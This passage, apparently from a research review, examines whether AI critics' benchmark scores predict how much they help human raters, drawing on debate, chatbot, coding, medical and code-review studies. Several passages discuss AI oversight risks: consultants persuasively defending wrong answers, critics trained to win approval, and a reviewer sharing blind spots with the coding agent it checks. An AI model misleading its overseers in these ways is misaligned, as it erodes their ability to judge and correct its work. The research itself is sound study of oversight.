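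Debate is the closest of these tasks to critique. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story picked an answer after three rounds. From the second round on, each debater could attack the other's arguments, much as a critic would. A program marked the quotations that appear in the story, so judges knew which to trust.

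Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a consultant (a single model that argued for one assigned answer), and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The main test used 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements.

The researchers then ranked 20 debaters, which were versions of four models, in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater received an Elo rating, a measure of skill based on wins and losses. When two copies of a debater argued against each other, the judge's accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the debater's rating. The claim in the paper's title is based on this result, which comes from model judges.

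Khan and colleagues repeated a small part of the comparison with human judges, using 519 judgements. They chose two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. The debater in the main test, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 141. People judged less accurately with either weaker debater than with GPT-4 models in any earlier batch, although the questions differed between batches. But they did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, even though the 139-point gap between them means that model judges would side with the higher-rated one about 69% of the time.

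The rating identified which of three debaters was best for human judges, but did not distinguish between the other two. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. Many critic scores also come from a model judge, so they could go wrong in the same way.

With consultants, the relation was reversed, and the model judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. Consultants defended the wrong answer half of the time regardless of their capability, so a stronger consultant was wrong just as often but more convincing. This result is too pessimistic for critics in general, because a better critic normally makes fewer false claims, but it is a fair warning about critics trained to win raters' approval.

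*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason to worry about a single persuasive adviser. When people had little confidence in their own answer, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident in the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that this advantage could shrink as models become more persuasive.

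In the debate experiment, people chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in two-thirds of those the debater with the correct answer had picked its quotations badly. A more capable model could choose better ones. In a survey of 16 judges, 81% reported relying mostly on the quotations, which fits with the advantage that Jain and colleagues found for showing evidence without the assistant's conclusions.

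### Two chatbots and a large gap

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, into conversations. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-4o for some workers and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, for the others. About half of the workers had to try each question themselves before asking the chatbot.

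Answering the questions alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Workers with GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than workers with Llama, or 5 points if they had to try the question first. Because the models were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally good without help, so these differences are also differences in uplift. They are between a fifth and just over a third of the gap between the models.

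The gap shrank because people's questions were less complete than the benchmark's, which limited what even a strong model could do. People also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's solo accuracy fails to predict the accuracy of people who use it. Much of their evidence concerns individual questions, where the correlation between the chatbot's solo accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. It should have been around 0.9 if the two measured the same thing. The correlation with uplift was about 0.26. But uplift is a difference between two noisy measurements, so with only a few answers per question, even a good predictor would correlate weakly with it. These correlations also mainly concern which questions the chatbot helps with, while a buyer wants to know which chatbot helps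 more. The benchmark ranked the chatbots correctly by how much they helped.

When the benchmark let models reply only with a letter, their accuracy differed from that of the people using them by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when the models could reply freely. Similarly, a benchmark that lets critics give only a verdict may predict how much they help overseers less well than one that scores their full comments.

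*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) gives a more optimistic account of what are probably the same data. It analyses results from 667 people with a statistical model that separates skill at solving problems alone from skill at working with AI, and allows for the difficulty of each question. Llama-3.1-8B raised performance by 23 percentage points and GPT-4o by 29. The stronger model helped significantly more, but the weaker one gave about four-fifths of the gain.

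Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the work, lists the tasks as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with the same two models as ChatBench. If the data are the same, the two papers count as one experiment, and citing one for each side of the argument would be a mistake. Both papers found that the better model helped people more, by 5 to 9 points in one analysis and 6 in the other, much less than its lead when working alone.

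People's skill at working with AI also affected the results. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what others know did better with a chatbot, but not when they worked alone. Ranking assistants by their solo scores leaves out this skill, but the skill would change the order of two assistants only if it mattered more with one than with the other.

### Programmers with seven models

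*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models, which tests a ranking better than comparing two. The 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without AI, and each of the others had one model, either in a chat window or as a tool that suggests code while the programmer types. The models came from four families with clearly different scores on standard coding benchmarks.

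Programmers without AI took about 400 seconds per task. The table lists the families from the highest benchmark score to the lowest.

| Model family | Change in average time per task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds faster |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower |

The weakest family on the benchmark, CodeLlama-7b, was also the least useful, and the other three all saved time. The rank correlation between score and time saved is 0.4. Without CodeLlama-7b it is −0.5, because the best model on the benchmark saved the least time of the remaining three. The time saved by those three differs by at most 18 seconds, which is well within the noise, so neither correlation deserves much weight on its own. Together they suggest that the score could identify a poor assistant but couldn't rank the good ones.

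Larger gaps in score didn't bring proportionally larger gains in speed either. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an uncertainty interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, further gains on a benchmark may not help in practice.

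The study has weaknesses that could hide a real relation. Each group had only about 25 to 40 people. The researchers tested GPT-4o later than the other models, without random assignment, and only as a chatbot. No group completed significantly more tasks than the programmers without AI, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short.

The benchmark predicted time saved better than programmers' preferences did. Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, and rated the larger model as less helpful, although it saved them more time. Some disliked its slow replies, or suggestions in the wrong programming language. Ranking critics by how helpful people find them could be misleading too, since an irritating critic may still help people find flaws.

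### Medical advice, where every model scored well

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), solo scores hardly predicted the results. In the experiment, 1,298 people in Britain read short descriptions of a medical problem, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

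| Assistant | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions that participants then listed, average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

People who consulted any of the three models identified relevant conditions less often than the control group and chose the right course of action about as often. The models' solo scores did not predict this.

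The scores were also of little use for ranking the assistants by how well their users did. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone, and its users listed the fewest relevant conditions, as the scores would predict. But Llama 3 scored higher than GPT-4o, while its users did slightly worse, though that difference was within the margin of error. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation most often, so its users apparently had the most trouble using what it told them.

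Part of the explanation is that the scores were all close to the maximum, so they barely distinguished the models. The models working alone did differ in how often they chose the right course of action (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3), but none of the groups that used them did significantly better or worse than the control group.

To find out where participants lost the benefit of the models' help, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Across all conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the relevant suggestions.

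The researchers tried two cheaper substitutes for human testing. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The second was a simulation in which a language model played the patient. Simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants, and the two groups did poorly on different scenarios. This mismatch casts doubt on experiments that use models in place of human raters, such as the one by Lan and colleagues, in which models used critiques to correct answers.

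### A forecasting pilot that can't test the ranking

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people in teams of three forecast events from a betting market. About half of them worked with one of four models. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. Multiplied by 100, it is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 25 for one who always answers 50%.

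The models alone scored 4.6 (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro), 5.5 (Qwen3) and 7.1 (Llama 3.1). People without AI scored 14.7. The paper doesn't break down people's scores by the model they used, so it can't show whether people did better with the better models. The "benchmark" that had almost no correlation with accuracy among people with AI was their own cognitive ability, which Ming treats as the human counterpart of a model's score.

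The pilot does show how widely results can differ between people with the same kind of help. Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, worse than any of the models. The nine who used the model to confirm their own guess scored 31.7, and the nine who went back and forth with it scored 3.8. The average over all 42 people works out to about 13.6, barely better than people without AI. Ming sorted people after the fact and acknowledges that the groups are small, so the way people worked may not have caused the difference.

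### When the assistant is better than the person

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Where the person alone was better than the AI alone, the two together outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI. Pairs also tended to lose more on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. Both results matter for raters, because strong models now outperform most of them on many tasks and their work is mostly decisions.

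People assisted by an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would without it. In the ChatBench experiment, people who used GPT-4o for mathematics were significantly more accurate than people alone and significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone, so the uplift was positive by the definition used for critics. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that raters lose part of what a strong critic offers, not that strong critics fail to help them.

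*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven studies of medical tasks such as reading X-rays and heart tracings. In three of them, people working with an AI outperformed both unassisted people and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than unassisted people, and people failed to correct its errors, which may explain why the pair did not outperform the AI alone.

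In Bansal and colleagues' model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or works alone, and the person's skill can determine which of two AIs is the better partner. Suppose AI X is right on 95% of one half of the tasks and 55% of the other half, averaging 75%, while AI Y is right on 80% of all tasks. Suppose also that both AIs report accurate confidence and that the effort of solving a task doesn't matter.

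An expert who is right 85% of the time will accept X's answers on the first half of the tasks, solve the second half alone, and be right on 90% overall. With Y, the expert has no reason to accept any answer and stays at 85%. X is therefore the better partner for the expert, though a benchmark would rank it below Y. A novice who is right 50% of the time should accept every answer from either AI, and will be right on 75% of tasks with X and 80% with Y, so the benchmark's ranking is correct for the novice.

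If the AI is better than the person on every kind of task and the person always accepts its advice, the most accurate AI is the best teammate. In practice, people override good advice and accept bad advice, as the medical studies show. People might get better at judging advice with experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the experiments in the meta-analysis, calls for more attention to that possibility. Raters who use the same critic for weeks might learn its weaknesses, though the practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained less from assistance than new raters did.

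### Which of these results apply to critics

Chatbots had poor results partly because participants asking for medical advice had to decide which symptoms to mention, and often left out important ones. This problem mostly disappears with a critic, which receives the whole question and answer. A critic's performance with raters should therefore be closer to its solo performance. A benchmark that supplies the same material as the rater's task should also predict the critic's usefulness to raters better than MedQA or MMLU did for chatbots.

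A rater who gets eight comments, three of them correct, still has to choose among them, just as participants in the medical experiment had to choose among two or three possible diagnoses. But the rater can often check a critic's comment, because the answer it concerns is in view. If a critic reports that a function fails on an empty list, the rater can run it on an empty list. The people in the medical experiment could not test whether a headache came from bleeding in the brain. Where raters can check comments, they can discard a weak critic's false alarms and keep a strong critic's correct comments, so a critic with a better score should help them more.

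Checking can also narrow the accuracy gap between critics without changing their order, as it did with chatbots in ChatBench, because raters remove some of the weaker critic's mistakes. The weaker critic would still take more of raters' time, since they would have more false alarms to dismiss. It would also still miss more flaws, and checking its comments would not recover them.

When a comment is hard to check, the raters' position is closer to that of the judges who heard a single consultant. Examples are "the legal argument overlooks a relevant precedent" for a rater who isn't a lawyer, and "the tone is too harsh" when reasonable people disagree. Raters may then accept comments because they are persuasive, and a critic's benchmark score would predict uplift only to the extent that correct comments are also the convincing ones. Khan and colleagues' debaters had to convince a judge who couldn't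 read the story, but each faced an opponent and had its quotations checked. A critic working alone usually has no opponent, and its quotations come from the answer under review, so checking them shows that the passage exists but not that the complaint about it is right.

The size of the score gap matters for critics as well. Solo scores separated GPT-4o from a model with 8 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-7b from higher-scoring models, but did little to rank the models near the top. Developers and buyers mostly choose between critics with similar scores. If raters gained about the same share of the score gap as users did in ChatBench, a 5-point benchmark lead would produce 1 to 2 points of uplift, and a difference in how clearly the critics write could easily cancel it.

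## AI code review in daily use

Developers deploy critics at scale mainly in code review. A programmer submits a proposed change to a project, called a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it before it is merged. An AI reviewer often comments too. The programmer's response stays on record, so researchers can see how people respond to hundreds of thousands of critiques without running an experiment. But nobody reviews the same pull request without the critic, so these records have no baseline for measuring the critic's uplift.

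### OpenAI's reviewer

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The researchers don't specify whether that figure covers OpenAI's own engineers, outside users or both.

The figure partly reflects OpenAI's preference for precision over recall. Instructions can shift this balance by telling the reviewer to report only the most critical errors or as much as possible. The narrower instruction would probably raise the share of comments that authors act on, but the reviewer would find fewer errors.

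The AI reviewer's comments led to a change 46% of the time on pull requests written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues call the reviewer "similarly effective" on both and take this as a sign that oversight isn't weakening. But the coding agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. The share of comments that lead to a change can't reveal these, because an error that both miss produces no comment.

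The company's test on known bugs is more informative about this, and less reassuring. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance fell more on Codex's code when it had a smaller thinking budget. The known bugs came from an earlier OpenAI review model's comments that people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any bugs that model missed.

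Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself and left the other 64% without comments. The most important question for over-reliance is whether people then checked those 64% less carefully, which acceptance rates don't measure. The researchers say that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. This is the outcome closest to uplift, but they give no number, and better coding models could have caused the same drop.

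OpenAI also reports that internal use exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets it had previously trusted, but it doesn't describe them. Still, if OpenAI's test sets had errors that surfaced only in use, buyers should expect similar errors in public benchmarks.

### A study at a home appliance company

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied the software division of Beko, a multinational home appliance company that had adopted an open-source AI reviewer running on GPT-4. The study is independent of the tool's maker, but Beko employs some of the researchers. Those from outside the company wrote the results and discussion.

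Beko required pull request authors to label what they had done about each comment. Of 1,408 comments on merged pull requests, they marked 73.8% as "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change. They marked 21.3% as "Won't Fix", the label for comments that were faulty or impossible to implement, and closed the remaining 4.9% for other reasons. The share resolved ranged from 55% to 90% across projects. Cihan and colleagues note that developers may have chosen "Resolved" when another label was correct, so the true share could be lower.

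In a survey of 22 developers, some complained that the AI reviewer reported mistakes that weren't mistakes and made suggestions unrelated to the task. One said that every fix set off another review, and that the later comments were mostly redundant. Asked how many of the issues the AI raised they could have found themselves, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), ten developers chose 3 and six chose 2. By their own estimate, the AI often pointed out things they would have missed, though they considered the issues only moderately important.

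Pull requests took longer to close after the AI reviewer arrived, but not in every project:

| | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
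| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The AI reviewer wrote an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, over ten times as many as the human reviewers. Authors had to deal with all of them, which may explain the delay. The comparison has no control group, though, and much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

In Project 2, pull requests closed in half the time, and human reviewers wrote nearly 80% fewer comments. Perhaps the AI was catching what they used to catch, or perhaps they had stopped looking. One developer feared the latter, describing colleagues who assume that the bot would have mentioned any other issue. In the model of assisted rating, reviewers who stopped looking would have a lower *k*, the share of the problems they would find alone that they still find with assistance. Cihan and colleagues did not measure how many bugs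 got through before and after the AI was introduced, which we would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

### What an accepted comment shows

Open-source projects accepted AI review comments at a similar rate to Beko. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) had left in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that the issue was fixed. By that rule, 71% of comments were useful (37,512 of 53,086).

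In earlier work, 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Studies also define acceptance differently. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the exact line it was attached to. That rule misses a fix made elsewhere in the code and counts an unrelated edit to the same line as adoption. A buyer therefore can't rank two AI reviewers by acceptance rates from different studies.

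Even with a single definition, an acceptance rate mixes several things together. If p is the critic's precision, a the share of its correct comments that people act on, and b the share of its false alarms that they act on, then

acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Over-reliance raises a critic's acceptance rate, the share of its comments that developers act on. If half of one critic's comments are correct, and developers act on all of those and none of the others, its acceptance rate is 50%. If 40% of another critic's comments are correct, and developers act on 80% of those and 30% of its false alarms, its acceptance rate is also 50% (32% plus 18%), but more than a third of the changes it prompts are to code with nothing wrong with it.

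Presentation also affects a and b. Cynthia and colleagues found that including replacement code was the strongest predictor of whether people resolved a comment, and that people acted less often on long and complex comments. Replacement code saves time. But a subtle flaw may need a long explanation, so people could accept comments more often from a critic that sticks to small flaws with ready-made fixes than from one that finds serious errors.

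Rejections are also hard to interpret. Among the unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was deliberate. But they could only study comments with replies, and people replied to just 7% of the unresolved ones.

A critic can also have a high acceptance rate and provide no uplift, as happened when Tufano and colleagues gave developers ChatGPT's reviews.

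### A benchmark with a penalty for noise

Some benchmarks are meant to predict how developers will respond. *CR-Bench* starts from real bug fixes, traces the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them, and keeps the cases that a model classifies as ones a careful reviewer could have caught. This gives 584 pull requests, 174 of which the researchers checked by hand.

A judge model sorts each of the AI reviewer's comments into one of three groups. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion is sound but concerns something else, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Two measures follow:

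usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise

The second measure is the usefulness rate divided by one minus that rate, so both measures always rank critics in the same order. The researchers tested two models on the 174 checked pull requests. Each model reviewed the code either in one pass or in several passes with instructions to look for bugs it had missed.

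| Critic | Known bugs found | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, several passes | 32.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, several passes | 27.6% | 47.7% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 2.89 |

The rank correlation between bugs found and usefulness is −0.6, so switching from one measure to the other nearly reverses the ranking of these four critics. Both measures come from the same comments on the same code.

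From the published rates, we estimate that GPT-5.2 found 47 bugs in one pass and wrote about 1,320 comments, about 216 of them noise. With several passes it found 57 bugs and wrote about 1,120 comments, about 380 of them noise. Using the cost formula with the earlier example's times (5 minutes to check any comment and another 20 for a false alarm), finding the ten extra bugs took about 2,250 more minutes of reviewer time. The extra passes are therefore worthwhile only if each of those bugs would otherwise have taken nearly four hours to clean up. This estimate ignores the valid suggestions that GPT-5.2 no longer made.

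The researchers present the signal-to-noise ratio as a proxy for developers' trust because engineers had told them that noisy tools slow their work. That is reasonable, but no developer judged any comment in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided which comments were useful, and the benchmark needs to predict whether developers would agree.

### Martian's two rankings

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Martian scored the same tools with both a fixed test and a ranking based on what developers did.

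The offline benchmark is a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts marked 136 issues. For the online benchmark, a program searches GitHub every day for merged pull requests on which an AI reviewer commented. GPT-5 Nano lists the AI's suggestions and the issues that developers dealt with afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of the AI's suggestions that match an issue developers dealt with, and recall is the share of those issues that the AI had raised. The researchers have scored more than 500,000 pull requests and report results for 18 tools.

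**The two rankings agree on precision but not on recall or F1.** Across the 11 tools in both benchmarks, the rank correlation for precision is 0.69, so a tool's two ranks typically differ by two or three places. With so few tools, the estimate is rough (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). It is still better evidence than a laboratory comparison of two critics, because it covers 11 critics and real users. A fixed test can evidently give some idea of which tools' comments developers will act on.

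Zhang and colleagues also had experts judge 150 comments without seeing how the developer had responded. The experts thought 60.7% of them raised real issues, and the tools that the experts rated higher also tended to have higher online precision (the rank correlation was again 0.69). So developers' actions are some evidence of whether comments are right.

The disagreement on recall matters more for uplift, because a critic helps most by finding errors that people would miss. Zhang and colleagues expected this disagreement. Offline recall counts an issue as missed if experts marked it and the tool didn't. Online recall counts an issue as missed only if a developer dealt with it without the tool's help. Suppose a pull request contains a security hole that nobody notices, and an AI reviewer suggests three better variable names. If the author changes all three names and nothing else, the tool's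 online precision and recall are both 100%. Online recall can rise when a tool prompts changes, however minor, and doesn't fall when everyone misses an error.

The fixed test has the opposite problem, because its list of issues is incomplete. Each time experts went over the same 50 pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous round had missed. At least three tools agreed on each of 41 concerns that aren't on the list. Some of these may not be real, since critics make similar mistakes, but a tool that finds an unlisted error is marked down for it. OpenAI may have run into this kind of inconsistency.

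More than half of the merged pull requests that AI reviewers had commented on showed no human comment or commit afterwards. The developer may have read the review and disagreed, or never opened it. Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases, which is sensible for measuring comment quality, but it means that a tool most people have stopped reading is scored only on the people who still respond.

The two benchmarks agree better on changes to a single tool. The researchers found five occasions when a tool's online F1 shifted abruptly and they had offline results from before and after. The offline score moved in the same direction all five times. The chance of that would be 1 in 32 if each direction were random, but this makes the agreement look more impressive than it is, because vendors presumably intend their updates to be improvements. Still, a team checking whether an update improves its current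 reviewer can probably trust a fixed test more than a team choosing between vendors can.

### Authors and vendors

Most of these figures record decisions by the code's authors, not independent raters. An author knows what the code is meant to do and can often tell at once whether a comment is right, while an RLHF rater or a colleague reviewing the pull request has to work that out. Authors also want their changes merged, and may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. Accepting is getting easier too, since authors often had Codex help with the change, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The figures may therefore overstate how well a critic would help someone judge unfamiliar work.

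Vendors also choose which results to publicize. In *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026), CodeRabbit announced that it had the highest online F1 score, 51.2%, and attributed its lower offline score to the offline benchmark's incomplete list of issues. That explanation is reasonable, but a vendor that scored highest offline could just as easily have pointed to the online benchmark's weaknesses.

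Augment, another vendor, did rank first on the offline test in early 2026, with an F1 of 53.8%, according to shmulc's newsletter *Stop “Vibe Merging”*. The test extends issue lists that Augment and a third vendor, Greptile, had published, and an employee of each company is among Zhang's co-authors. These ties don't show that the test is biased, but Augment was already familiar with some of the material. The same newsletter reports that Qodo rose from fifth place to second after it discovered that the test had used an outdated configuration of its product. A buyer who had read the ranking a few weeks earlier would have underestimated Qodo.

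Companies can run better tests than these by randomly giving users different versions of a product. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with the results of twenty such experiments. The product suggests code edits instead of criticizing code, but the researchers were also testing whether offline scores predict how users respond. Models whose edits were rejected more often on one offline test also had more suggestions dismissed by users. Another test, with 19 cases of known failures, helped screen out bad candidates but did not strongly predict users' overall response. The researchers conclude that they have not established that their offline scores can predict results in advance.

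## From mathematics and code to open-ended work

Critique benchmarks consist largely of mathematics and code, but developers also want critics for research reviews, policy summaries and advice, which have no answer key. Critics that score well on the benchmarks may not do as well on that work, since critics' scores fell even when they moved from open-source to company code.

### What makes a flaw easy to score

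McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on code partly because code is "crisp", meaning people can tell fairly easily whether a reported problem is real and important. A simple bug is on particular lines, and a failing test settles most arguments about it. Mathematics has similar advantages. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of model-written answers to olympiad problems, critics check solutions step by step under the competition rule that a solution earns full marks only if all of it is correct.

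A policy summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a report finds that free school meals raised attendance in cities, did nothing in villages and cost twice the budget. If a summary mentions only the gains in cities, a critic has no false sentence to quote. A rater who advises a city council might reasonably call the omission minor, while one who advises a rural district might reasonably call it the summary's main fault.

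To score a critic's recall on a benchmark, somebody has to list the real flaws, and on open-ended work two experts would write different lists. Measuring uplift has the same problem, because researchers need that list to count how many flaws raters catch with the critic's help.

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten criteria from the guidelines of computer science conferences and scientific journals by whether anyone can establish the truth at the time of the decision. They considered only completeness of reporting relatively reliable. They judged that five others, including technical correctness, can be partly checked, and that novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue have no reliable truth to check against. The sorting is their own judgement, but it suggests that a benchmark of known flaws can cover little of a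 research review.

### Flaws that consist of missing text

Even the criterion that Wang and colleagues consider most reliable is hard for critics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools on the papers. The models found the first batch of errors too easily, so Litvak made the set harder, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

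Litvak removed the pre-registration details from one paper, along with the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would then ask whether the authors had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems raised this question.

People probably struggle to notice omissions too, so a critic that noticed them could help a lot. Its score on a benchmark made only of inserted mistakes would not reflect that ability. However, seven errors are too few to measure the size of the blind spot, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

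Litvak's test also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning wrote 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. The other comments may identify real faults in the original papers or may be false alarms. A human reviewer would have to sort through about 70 comments per paper, but the test didn't include human reviewers.

### A code critic on answers that were mostly not code

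The most direct evidence that a critic's skill can carry over from code comes from McAleese and colleagues. They took a version of CriticGPT that had been trained as a critic on code and ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

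The 24% is a share of the answers the critic objected to, while the 6% comes from a second rating done without a critic, so the two figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of errors people noticed. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and second raters working alone would mark down 60. If the critic objects to 250 answers and contractors confirm 24% of the objections, they also mark down 60. The critic has then saved people from rereading 750 answers, but they have found no more problems than before. If it objects to 800, they mark down 192. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic objected to.

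False alarms that contractors accepted may also have inflated the 24%, and there were no known flaws to check their judgments against. The result pools code with all other answers, so the critic may have done much better on code than on the rest.

Still, the critic found hundreds of confirmed problems in mostly non-code answers, which suggests its skill isn't confined to code. The reward model that scores critiques also helped here. When the researchers prioritised answers whose critiques had high scores, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer made-up ones. However, they had trained that model partly on ordinary ChatGPT data, so its success isn't purely a transfer from code.

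Another of their results suggests that scores become less dependable when raters don't know the flaws in advance. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of poorly rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Raters judging critiques of a policy summary would usually have no such description, and flaws there are less clear-cut than in code.

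Disagreement of this kind can hide a real relation between benchmark scores and uplift. In the standard statistical model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the uplift figures),

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.9, a study would find about 0.72. If both are 0.4, it would find 0.32. Researchers can average out random noise by adding items and raters. But if raters disagree because they hold different standards, as the city and rural advisers do, the average may not match what any of them needs.

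### Forty-five scientists judge the judges

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, one at a time, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from three AI models, which could search the web and read the supplementary files and code. For each paper, a scientist from the same field also chose the best and worst human reviewer.

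| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct ones, 0 to 2 | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the best human's, but the correct ones were more significant. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five criticisms per paper and so gave it reason to pick the most serious. Human reviewers averaged nearly nine and could include minor ones. The models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

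When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time and on its significance 59.9% of the time. Part of this gap is due to luck. Correctness had two levels instead of three, and most criticisms were correct, so scientists were more likely to agree on it by chance. On one measure that corrects for this, agreement was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, but on another, Cohen's kappa, it was poor for both (0.28 and 0.31).

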